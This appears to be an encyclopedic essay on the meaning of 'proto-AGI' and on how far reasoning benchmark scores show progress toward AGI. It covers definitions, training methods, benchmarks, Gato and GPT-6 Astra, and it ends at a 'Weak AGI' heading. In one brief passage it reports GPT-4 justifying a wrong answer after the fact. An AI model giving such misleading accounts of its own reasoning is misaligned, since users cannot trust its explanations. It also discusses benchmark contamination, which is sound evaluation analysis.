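# Proto-AGI and whether gains on reasoning benchmarks show progress toward artificial general intelligence

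## Artificial general intelligence, reasoning models and reasoning tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. There is no agreed test for it, but there are many narrower tests, many of them collections of hard problems in mathematics, science or puzzle-solving. When a new model does much better on these than the previous one, somebody usually calls it an early or partial AGI, or "proto-AGI". On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the AGI era had begun (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). How much progress toward AGI such a score shows, if any, depends largely on how AGI is defined.

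### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried about factories and armies that could run without people, and his definition reflects that worry. It covers systems that equal or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in practically any industrial or military job, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The systems do not need to be conscious or resemble a brain.

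The phrase was invented a second time around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls hearing of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The alternative "strong AI" implied that other researchers' systems were weak, and philosophers already used it in discussing whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel concedes that "general" is not quite right either, since no real intelligence is good at everything.

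The new name, "artificial general intelligence", was partly a protest against the direction of AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the name appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, where the Deep Blue computer had beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the name as a put-down of everyone who worked on those tasks.

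The meaning of AGI has since changed. Early definitions included physical work. In one well-known test, a machine has to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. As robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer. Some developers then narrowed it further to economically valuable computer work, as Science News described in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Others now use AGI to mean something far more intelligent than any human. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were general but not very capable, so by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago.

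### Three definitions and one imaginary system

The definition closest to the ordinary sense of the words compares a system with the whole range of a person's mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 points to 7, less than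 a quarter of the total gain, and can never add more than 10 points to a model's score.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's definition, but without the military uses. It lists no required abilities and sets no conditions on how the system does the work. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their own score measures something else and does not directly predict automation. The charter leaves unclear whether "most" refers to wages, hours or number of occupations, and whether manual work counts. If it does, no chatbot is close to meeting the definition. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

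François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, argues against judging a system by its skills at all, because a developer with enough data can give it those skills. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, at least as efficiently as a person does.

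Suppose an office system does bookkeeping, contract drafting, programming, claims handling and several hundred other desk jobs without supervision, and does them better than the people who hold them. Together, those jobs make up most of a country's wage bill. The system gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities, but it retains nothing from one day to the next. Its developer has to train it on millions of worked examples for each new kind of job, whereas a human trainee would need a few months of working beside someone.

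This system is AGI under the charter's definition. Under the breadth definition it is close, at 90%, and will stay there until someone gives it a lasting memory. It is far from AGI under the efficiency definition, however many jobs it does, because the number of jobs mostly reflects its developer's supply of examples. People could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. If it doubled its score on a reasoning test, they still could not tell from the score under which definition it had moved closer to AGI.

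Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that place a system within a scheme of capabilities, and under those based on human psychology and on learning efficiency. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, and another judge might place a definition or two differently. Even so, the definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what a system can do would not necessarily lead their supporters to agree.

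### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the model picks up grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world in the process. Such a model tends to answer a mathematics question immediately, but researchers noticed that it did better if the prompt included a line like "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model with further training that makes it work through intermediate steps by default. OpenAI introduced an early one, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of the method a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

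The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, giving its reasoning before its answer. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for following this format, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

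The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, by computing

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the mean reward of the 16 and s is their standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training nudges the model toward the text of the four and away from the text of the twelve, with a penalty for moving too far in one go. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every value of A is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. Useful problems are therefore ones that the model can solve sometimes.

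After about 10,000 rounds of this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model had begun checking its work and going back to try other approaches, and at one stage of training the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning.

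This kind of training works where a machine can check the answer, so its gains are uneven. DeepSeek's first version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did less well at writing and open-ended questions, so the company added further stages of training to fix these problems. OpenAI found that human judges strongly preferred an early release of o1 to its predecessor for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Most well-known reasoning tests also consist of problems with checkable answers, because those are easy to score. Developers therefore train hardest on the same type of problem that the tests use.

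A reasoning model also needs computation while answering, called inference compute, and more of it generally raises the model's score. On the 2024 AIME, o1 got 74% with one try per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, got 12%. Most of the gain from 12% to 93% came from the new model, but 19 points came from using more computation on the same model, so comparing two published scores requires knowing how much computation each one used.

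### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the sample questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery concerns a 2 kg object that moves at a constant 3 m/s: what is the net force on it? The answer is zero, because an object needs no net force to keep a constant velocity. A scorer compares the reply with the answer key, and the benchmark score is usually the percentage of replies that match. A test-taker who multiplies the two numbers gets 6 and no credit. One who remembers Newton's first law answers at once, and one who half-remembers it may work it out. Those two get the same mark, and the mark does not show which of them was reasoning. (Hendrycks and colleagues file the question under general knowledge.)

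A percentage means little without a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same problems. These groups differ a lot, so "human-level" can mean different things on different tests. DeepSeek used the average competitor in the AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs. When o1 beat them, the company cautioned that o1 was better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve, but not better than a PhD in every respect. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

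Chollet's complaint about skills gained through built-in knowledge or heavy training applies directly to benchmarks. Developers who know the questions in advance can build in the relevant knowledge or train on enough near-copies to raise the score, which then doesn't show whether the system can solve new kinds of problems. Test-makers therefore publish some problems to show researchers what the test is like, and keep back a held-out set for the scores that count. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, has a public part and a "semi-private" part, which is unpublished but is shown to companies' models during testing.

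Holding out test problems works only to the extent that they stay secret. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, which take professional mathematicians hours. Science News noted that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to the test data while it was building o3. This does not prove that the access raised the score, but outsiders cannot rule that out from the score alone.

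A layer of software called the harness connects the model to the test problems. It controls what input the model receives, how much of its earlier work it can review and which tools it can use. The harness hardly matters for a one-line physics question, but it can make a very large difference in a long game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

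Tests eventually become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. By September 2024 OpenAI no longer found MATH and GSM8K, two popular sets of mathematics problems, useful for telling leading models apart; o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. Two years later OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability on that sort of problem, but not how far it exceeds that level. Test-makers then write harder tests, often choosing problems because current models fail them, so scores start low again. This cycle partly explains why reported gains can look so dramatic. The same improvement in the same model may raise its score from 5% to 60% on a new test and from 97% to 98% on an old one.

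## What people mean by "proto-AGI"

"Proto-AGI" has no agreed definition, and nobody has a test for it. People have used the word since at least 2011, usually without explaining it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, come close to a definition when they mention "proto-AGI systems" that represent dramatic partial progress toward human-level AGI. They use the term only when admitting that they would find it hard to write a rigorous test separating such systems from narrow AI, meaning AI for one task or a few. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop largely to invent such tests, but reached no definitive conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt were discussing whether a government could ban AGI research. A law would have to state when a search engine, a call-center chatbot or a cleaning robot had become too general, and they did not see how anyone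 could draw that line.

People use "proto-AGI" in at least four senses. Evidence that would settle whether a system is proto-AGI in one sense is often irrelevant in another.

### Four senses

Some people use "proto-AGI" to mean a partial AGI, a system that has some components of general intelligence and lacks others. Applying this meaning requires a list of components, such as the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and a minimum number that a system must have. A system qualifies if it has at least the minimum but not the full list. Without a minimum, almost any system qualifies, even GPT-4, which scores 27% under that definition. People can also easily credit a system with a component it doesn't have. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, Goertzel recalls finding out as a teenager that a program on the limited computers of the time could beat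 him at checkers. Many tasks that seem to require general intelligence when a person does them turned out to need only a simple algorithm.

Others mean a system that is weak but general, like a ten-year-old, who is worse than an adult at nearly every mental task but can begin to learn almost any kind. A system is proto-AGI in this sense if, with enough instruction, it can make at least a clumsy start on every kind of cognitive task that people do. Test scores matter little here, because a weak system is expected to score low, and a very high score in mathematics covers only one kind of task.

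A third group uses "proto-AGI" to mean a seed, a design that could grow into AGI if someone enlarged it, trained it for longer or added parts. Such a design may score close to zero on every benchmark today. Calling it proto-AGI is a forecast that someone will eventually build an AGI by extending it. The forecast fails if the design stops improving or if AGI is built around something else. Testing the current system can't settle the forecast, though the results of earlier attempts to enlarge the design are some evidence.

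Finally, "proto-AGI" can be a hedge meaning that a system is impressive but not AGI. In this sense, the term applies to any system that can do things its predecessors could not but still falls short of AGI. Unless AGI is defined very leniently, that includes nearly every new leading model, so using the term this way is seldom wrong but conveys little about the system.

The imaginary office system described earlier does several hundred desk jobs but remembers nothing from one day to the next. It fits some senses of "proto-AGI" but not others. It is a partial AGI, because it has nine of the ten abilities, and the word also fits as a hedge. It is not "weak but general", because its developer must retrain it on millions of examples before it can begin a new kind of job. It is a seed if somebody can add a lasting memory without redesigning the rest.

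### Legg's checklist and Goertzel's research systems

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, used to publish a yearly forecast on his blog. On 31 December 2011 he kept his estimate for human-level AGI unchanged. It was a skewed (log-normal) distribution with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He added a prediction that he would see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years.

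Legg's proto-AGI would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of them learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including some that were new to it. This describes a system that is weak but general, or at least a good approximation of one. Because Legg listed specific abilities and gave a deadline, his use of "proto-AGI" is the easiest to check.

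The deadline passed at the end of 2019. By then researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but in separate systems, and apparently nobody had tried to combine them all. Some readers who later revisited the prediction thought a determined team could have built such a system in 2019. They may be right, but Legg had predicted that he would see one, so his prediction was wrong as written. He now uses different terms. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his scale begins with an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is a much higher bar than his proto-AGI of 2011.

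Goertzel has used the word mainly for experimental systems like his own. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a software platform meant to combine several kinds of memory, reasoning, perception and learning. Goertzel and colleagues believe its design is broad enough to reach human-level AGI and go beyond it. They mention "AGI or proto-AGI systems" in passing, while explaining how a theory of mind helps a researcher judge which designs are promising. In this seed sense, whether a program is a proto-AGI depends much more on the soundness of its design than on its present abilities. They also predict that large language models, or anything centered on them, will not reach human-level AGI.

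A seed also has to grow, which complicates testing. Bieger et al. (2014), in *Raising AI*, mention a proposal to assess the "developmental stage of proto-AGI" in a setting like a human preschool. They distinguish a system's potential intelligence from the intelligence it has realized, and argue that good teaching brings the second closer to the first. A system that fails the preschool tests might therefore have a poor design or might just have had too little teaching. The distinction is reasonable, since we don't judge a baby's potential by what it can already do. But it also lets supporters of any unsuccessful design blame the teaching, and outsiders will find that explanation hard to rule out.

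### Gao's plan for building an agent around a language model

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently on almost any subject. Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, argued that it was not AGI because it had no memory of past conversations and pursued no goals. But Gao thought a later, better model of the same type could be the central part of a proto-AGI, and described how the rest would work.

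The plan relies on how training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The first big reductions come from learning grammar and how to stay on topic. After that, the remaining errors are mostly in places where good prediction takes knowledge. For example, knowing what happens to glass helps a model continue a sentence about a wine glass falling onto a stone floor. Gao therefore expected that reducing the loss further would force a model to form a world model, a working picture of which events lead to which. The loss can't fall below a limit called the Shannon entropy of the language, because people's writing is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. A model that reached this limit would write text that nobody could tell from a person's.

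A user can get at this knowledge simply by describing a situation and an action in ordinary words. The model then continues the text with what happens next.

A world model doesn't choose anything by itself, so Gao added a goal and a search procedure. The language model lists some actions that are possible in the current situation. It predicts the result of each, lists the actions possible after that, and so on, and at the end it estimates how much of the goal each imagined future achieves. The search program, a version of the Monte Carlo tree search that game-playing systems use, averages these estimates:

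Q(s, a) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here s is the present situation, a is a possible first action, n is the number of simulated futures that begin with that action, and each R is the total reward in one of them. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. In Gao's example, the goal is to get as many paperclips as possible. Suppose the agent has $100 and simulates buying from an online auction four times. Three of the purchases bring 10,000 paperclips each, and the fourth brings none because the seller never ships them, so Q is the average, 7,500. Four simulated purchases from a wholesaler bring 8,000 each, so the agent buys from the wholesaler, even though the auction could have brought more.

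"Buy from the wholesaler" is too vague for a computer to carry out, so the language model breaks it into smaller steps and translates those into code, commands or keystrokes. Memory is also stored as text. Other software turns images and web pages into words, and the model summarizes what it has observed and occasionally deletes what no longer matters.

Gao called the plan a thought experiment and did not think GPT-3 was good enough for it. The plan depended on larger models having much better world models, and Gao divided that into two questions. The first was whether anyone would train a model whose loss came close enough to the floor, which was most likely. The second was how close is close enough, which nobody knew. Another difficulty is that the search relies entirely on the futures the model predicts. In the paperclip example, if the model underestimates how often sellers cheat, running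 more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

This is again the seed sense, and Gao's prediction can now be compared with later systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes a model that, once given a goal, can fill in forms, research a topic online, edit spreadsheets, and install and troubleshoot software largely on its own. The notes that Astra carries forward in ARC Prize's standard harness resemble Gao's text memory. The search works differently, because a reasoning model tries and abandons approaches within one long passage of text and needs no separate program to manage a tree. Still, Gao was right that a language model could become the core of a useful agent. The success of such agents doesn't settle whether a language model can also become the core of an AGI, which Goertzel and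 colleagues deny.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, gave people an actual system to argue about. It was a single neural network that could perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting, and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Its output could be words, button presses or joint movements, depending on the context. It learned all these tasks by imitation. For games and robotics, DeepMind trained it mostly on demonstrations by specialist AI agents, each of which had learned one task by trial and error. For language, DeepMind used text and images from the web.

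DeepMind compared Gato with the specialists on the control tasks, averaging 50 attempts at each. Gato reached at least half the specialist's performance on 450 tasks and matched it on nearly 200. Its conversation was rudimentary.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a long Future Timeline forum thread whose replies still carry the older title "Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI", has a good sample of reactions to DeepMind's Gato. One poster, whose signature line matches that of the futurist writer Yuli Ban, thought Gato was "too small and weak" to be a proto-AGI, but was thrilled by its generality and thought that mattered far more than strength. As the excitement grew, posters became more cautious and settled on the phrase "less-narrow AI". A former AI researcher, in a comment reposted from another site, had the opposite complaint. DeepMind called Gato a "generalist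 agent", which in this person's view only meant an agent with many facets, and that is different from the generality in AGI.

Weakness is a poor objection if a proto-AGI is supposed to be weak. Lack of generality is a stronger one, and a DeepMind experiment supports it. The researchers gave Gato a few demonstrations of tasks it had never seen and compared it with an untrained network given the same demonstrations. Gato learned faster, but only when the new task resembled those it had trained on. Training on control tasks helped with new control tasks, while training only on text and images did not. People transfer more of what they learn. Someone who has read a book about sailing, for example, is at least a little better prepared to sail. Gato looks more like a large collection of skills stored in one network than like a beginner at everything.

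A larger Gato might have done better. Performance rose with size across the three versions DeepMind trained, and even the largest was small. One outside estimate put its training cost at around $50,000, against more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's large language model from that spring. An imitator can outdo its teachers, though some commentators assumed it couldn't and so doubted that size would help much. A network that has learned a teacher's method need not copy the teacher's occasional mistakes, and it can combine one teacher's strong opening with another's strong endgame. Gato already equaled or beat its specialist teachers on about a third of the tasks. Whether the design was an early step toward AGI remains unknown, because Gato still had no true successor in 2026, according to Ban.

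Some readers took Gato as fulfilling Legg's prediction about two and a half years late. On a strict reading of the prediction, Gato does not qualify. It handled vision, movement and a little language, but none of its tasks involved sound, and it had a limited record on unfamiliar problems.

### From benchmark scores to a merged model

By early 2025, the term "proto-AGI" had become loosely associated with reasoning scores. Smith (2025), a journalist writing in Forbes, reported that OpenAI's o1 had scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad and that o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, the earliest of Chollet's puzzle tests. Later in the article, Smith wrote that language models, and models that handle several kinds of input, were already showing "proto-AGI traits", namely generalization across tasks, reasoning over several kinds of input, and adaptability. Smith used the term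 in its partial sense and did not present the scores as proof of these traits.

News Minimalist's digest of the article, *Advancements in artificial intelligence signal emergence of general intelligence in 2025* (2025), does put the two together, in a sentence stating that OpenAI's models demonstrate proto-AGI traits and achieve high scores on challenging benchmarks. The scores are poor evidence for the three traits, though readers who saw only the digest would naturally take them as the evidence. The mathematics exam covers one subject, and the puzzles bear on adaptability but are all of one general kind.

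Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set a different condition at the end of 2025. When Hannah Fry asked him on the company's podcast what came closest to his vision of AGI, he named Gemini 3, the company's main language model; Nano Banana Pro, which makes and labels images; Genie, which generates worlds that a user can move around in; and SIMA, an agent that acts inside video games. He said the company would eventually have to merge them into one big model, which "might start becoming a candidate for Proto-AGI".

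Gemini 3 led on a range of benchmarks at the time, as Fry pointed out, but Hassabis still did not call it a proto-AGI. One reason is that he thinks language leaves out much of what people learn from experience, such as how objects move and how much force a joint needs. His researchers were building simple physics tests, with balls rolling down tracks, to find out whether the company's video models had captured Newton's laws. The scenes these models had produced so far looked right to a casual viewer but were not accurate enough to rely on for robots.

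Hassabis also listed things that AGI will need and that a merger would not obviously provide. Models need to be more consistent, since those that win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad still make trivial mistakes in logic and play chess poorly. They also need continual learning, so that they keep learning after release, and a better sense of when they don't know the answer. His candidate is therefore a partial AGI, with a wide range of senses and actions but some important gaps. It is not purely a seed, because he does not expect scaling up alone to close those gaps. His lab divides its effort about equally between scaling up and new ideas, and he is betting that AGI will take both.

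### Ban's bar and Bauschard's verdict

Ban proposed a much stricter usage in 2026 that distinguishes general capability from general function. A system with general capability can do many different things, while one with general function can also finish the job when something unexpected happens. Suppose a robot arm takes parts off a conveyor belt and one part falls off and rolls under a table. A scripted robot keeps grabbing at the empty belt. A better one detects the problem and calls a person. A system with general function finds the part, fetches it and carries on. Ban observes that supermarkets have automated the scanning of clean barcodes for decades but still employ clerks to deal with crushed tomatoes, missing barcodes and angry customers.

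Ban places today's chatbots and coding agents in an intermediate class called "artificial expert intelligence", which has general capability but still needs people to correct it. Ban reserves "proto-AGI" for the first machines that have general capability and don't need this correction, which should be able to handle every task in every job. This is closest to the weak-but-general sense, though these machines would be much less weak. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to do only "most" valuable work, so a system could be an AGI by that definition and still fall short of Ban's proto-AGI. Ban thinks the change to general function will come suddenly, at a threshold, and considers Gato nearer to it than most current leading models, although Gato could not keep learning new kinds of skill and had no coherent world model. A poster in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*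 raised the learning problem in 2022, pointing out that developers train transformers, the kind of network behind Gato, only once, and that continuous learning would take a new architecture.

Few people apply so high a standard. On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Bauschard (2026) called it "Proto-AGI" in the subtitle of *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. Bauschard, who writes about education, saw a major advance in computer use, rapid learning and sustained reasoning, but the public evidence did not yet show that Astra could cope with everything a person meets in ordinary life, come up with original ideas, or do most paid jobs better than people. These strengths and gaps would support a claim in the partial sense. But Bauschard mainly wanted to avoid calling Astra an AGI or dismissing it as hype, both of which seemed too easy, so the label is mostly a hedge. Bauschard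 also thought the exact label might matter less than people suppose, at least for schools, because a system can upset the assumptions behind schooling without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI.

Others reached much the same judgment without using the term "proto-AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress toward generalization but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that ARC-AGI-3 covers only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new kinds of problems without relying on learned knowledge) and efficient adaptation. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name.

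### Three systems compared

GPT-3, Gato and Astra differ enormously in ability, so they are a fair trial of how much each sense can distinguish.

| System | Partial | Weak but general | Seed | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | True. Fluent language and wide knowledge, but no memory of past conversations and no goals | False. It handled only text | Open. Later agents are built around language models, but none is an undisputed AGI | Fits |
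| Gato (2022) | True. Vision, movement and a little language, but no hearing and little transfer between unlike tasks | Probably false. Its skills did not help with new kinds of task | Open. It has no much larger version to judge by | Fits |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | True. Strong on unfamiliar games and computer use, much less so on automating workflows | Unproven. It is hardly weak, and nobody has shown that it can make a start on everything | Open. It depends on what designers can add without replacing the core | Fits |

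The partial sense and the hedge fit all three systems, including GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic, and Astra, which completes 72.6% of the tasks on a computer-use test, according to Business Standard. Readers can therefore learn very little from the word about how far AI advanced between those two. The partial sense would become informative if people listed the components they have in mind and how many a system needs, as Legg more or less did in 2011.

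The weak-but-general entry is the one that new evidence could most easily change. For Astra, the useful evidence would be whether the model can begin to learn the kinds of task that current tests leave out. A few more points on a reasoning test would not help, because the model's ability to reason about that sort of problem is no longer in doubt.

Reasoning scores have some bearing on whether a system is proto-AGI in the seed sense. If a design keeps improving as its developers enlarge it, they have reason to expect more improvement, and if it stops, they have reason to try a different design. But the improvement has to extend to the abilities the design still lacks. GPT-3's successors got much better at mathematics, but that is weak evidence about whether they can acquire a lasting memory.

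### What the prefix assumes

Linguists can call the common ancestor of English, German and Swedish "Proto-Germanic" because they know the descendants and have worked backward from them. Nobody can work backward from AGI, so a person who calls a system a proto-AGI is guessing that AGI will descend from it.

The guess could easily be wrong. The researchers who took up the name "AGI" did so partly because they thought systems like Deep Blue led away from their goal. Goertzel and colleagues now take a similar view of language models. If they are right, Astra is not a proto-AGI in the literal sense of the prefix, however well it does on ARC-AGI-3. Some obscure research program with no notable benchmark scores may be one instead. If Gao was right, GPT-3 already had the essential part in 2020.

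Only the seed sense openly includes this forecast. A partial AGI may never become a complete one if no one manages to connect its components to the missing ones, and a system can be impressive without leading to anything more general. People who use "proto-AGI" in these other senses still imply that the system is on the way to AGI, often without intending to and usually without giving a reason. "Less-narrow AI", the phrase from the Gato thread, is clumsier, but it describes what a system can do now without predicting what it will lead to.

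## Emerging AGI, weak AGI and the claim that AGI has arrived

Several other labels mean roughly the same as "proto-AGI" and have clearer definitions. The closest is "Emerging AGI", one level in a grid that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Forecasters use "weak AGI" for a system that passes four particular tests. Some writers use no qualifier because they think current systems are already AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two of the industry's best-known executives made much the same claim.

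### The Levels of AGI grid

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level, which the paper divides into narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

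| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
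| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is measured against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated it an Emerging AGI.

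"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must do at a given level, though it says the share is likely to be very high. Suppose the list has 100 tasks. A system performs at the Expert level on 30, at the Competent level on another 25 and at the Emerging level on another 40, and it fails the last 5. It is Competent or better on 55 tasks and Emerging or better on 95. If the required share is half, the system is a Competent AGI. If the share is 90%, the same system is an Emerging AGI. Now suppose the 30 Expert tasks are all in mathematics and programming, and a new version becomes superhuman at every one of them. Its level stays the same under either rule because its performance on the other 70 tasks has not improved.

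Emerging AGI is the closest defined counterpart to "proto-AGI" in the weak-but-general sense, since it requires a wide range of abilities but no great skill. It would roughly cover the system that Legg, one of the paper's authors, predicted in 2011, although his forecast included movement control and the grid excludes physical tasks. However, an Emerging AGI counts as an AGI of the lowest level, whereas a proto-AGI comes before AGI. The rating describes only present ability, so ChatGPT will still have been an Emerging AGI in 2023 even if researchers reach the higher levels with a completely different design.

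Breadth is harder to check than skill. Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and put ChatGPT in the general column without reporting tests of how well it learned new skills or whether it asked for help when it needed to. They did not propose a benchmark, because they thought choosing the tasks would take many people from different fields.

"Levels of AGI" places other people's definitions on its grid. Legg's definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, best fits the Competent level. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional, two levels higher. Whether a claim that AGI has arrived is correct could therefore depend on which level it refers to.

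### The "sparks" paper

In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long report on an early version of GPT-4. They thought one could reasonably view the model as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI. They were describing a "proto-AGI", mostly in the partial sense, without using the term. The researchers started from a list of abilities that psychologists associate with intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and looked for each in GPT-4.

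Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, explained the approach on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He did not trust the usual benchmarks because they might have been in GPT-4's training data. BIG-bench, a large benchmark collection, had a code hidden in its files to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck therefore looked for requests that nobody would have put online. He asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was abstract but had the defining parts of a unicorn, and he concluded that the model understood the concept.

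GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for programming jobs, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the practice site. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember their work from one day to the next, so they don't test for it.

GPT-4 was clearly weak at planning. Bubeck gave it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which digit to change to get a particular new result. GPT-4 picked a digit without trying the alternatives, then produced a justification for its wrong answer. It did much better at arithmetic when the researchers told it to write out the intermediate steps first. Developers later trained reasoning models to do this routinely.

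The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the report was closer to a press release than to science. He asked whether a calculator or Siri might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. A calculator is easy to rule out because it does only one kind of task, but Siri is harder to rule out because "early" and "incomplete" set no threshold.

Marcus's more serious complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data. Outsiders could not tell which problems were new to the model, so they could not test whether it generalized. He and Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 might have seen the published tests. Bubeck's solution was to make up new ones, which is a reasonable way to form an opinion but gives other people weaker evidence, because an improvised test has no human baseline or agreed score. Each new test may also work only once, since Marcus had heard that OpenAI was adding users'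 experiments to its training data.

### Weak AGI

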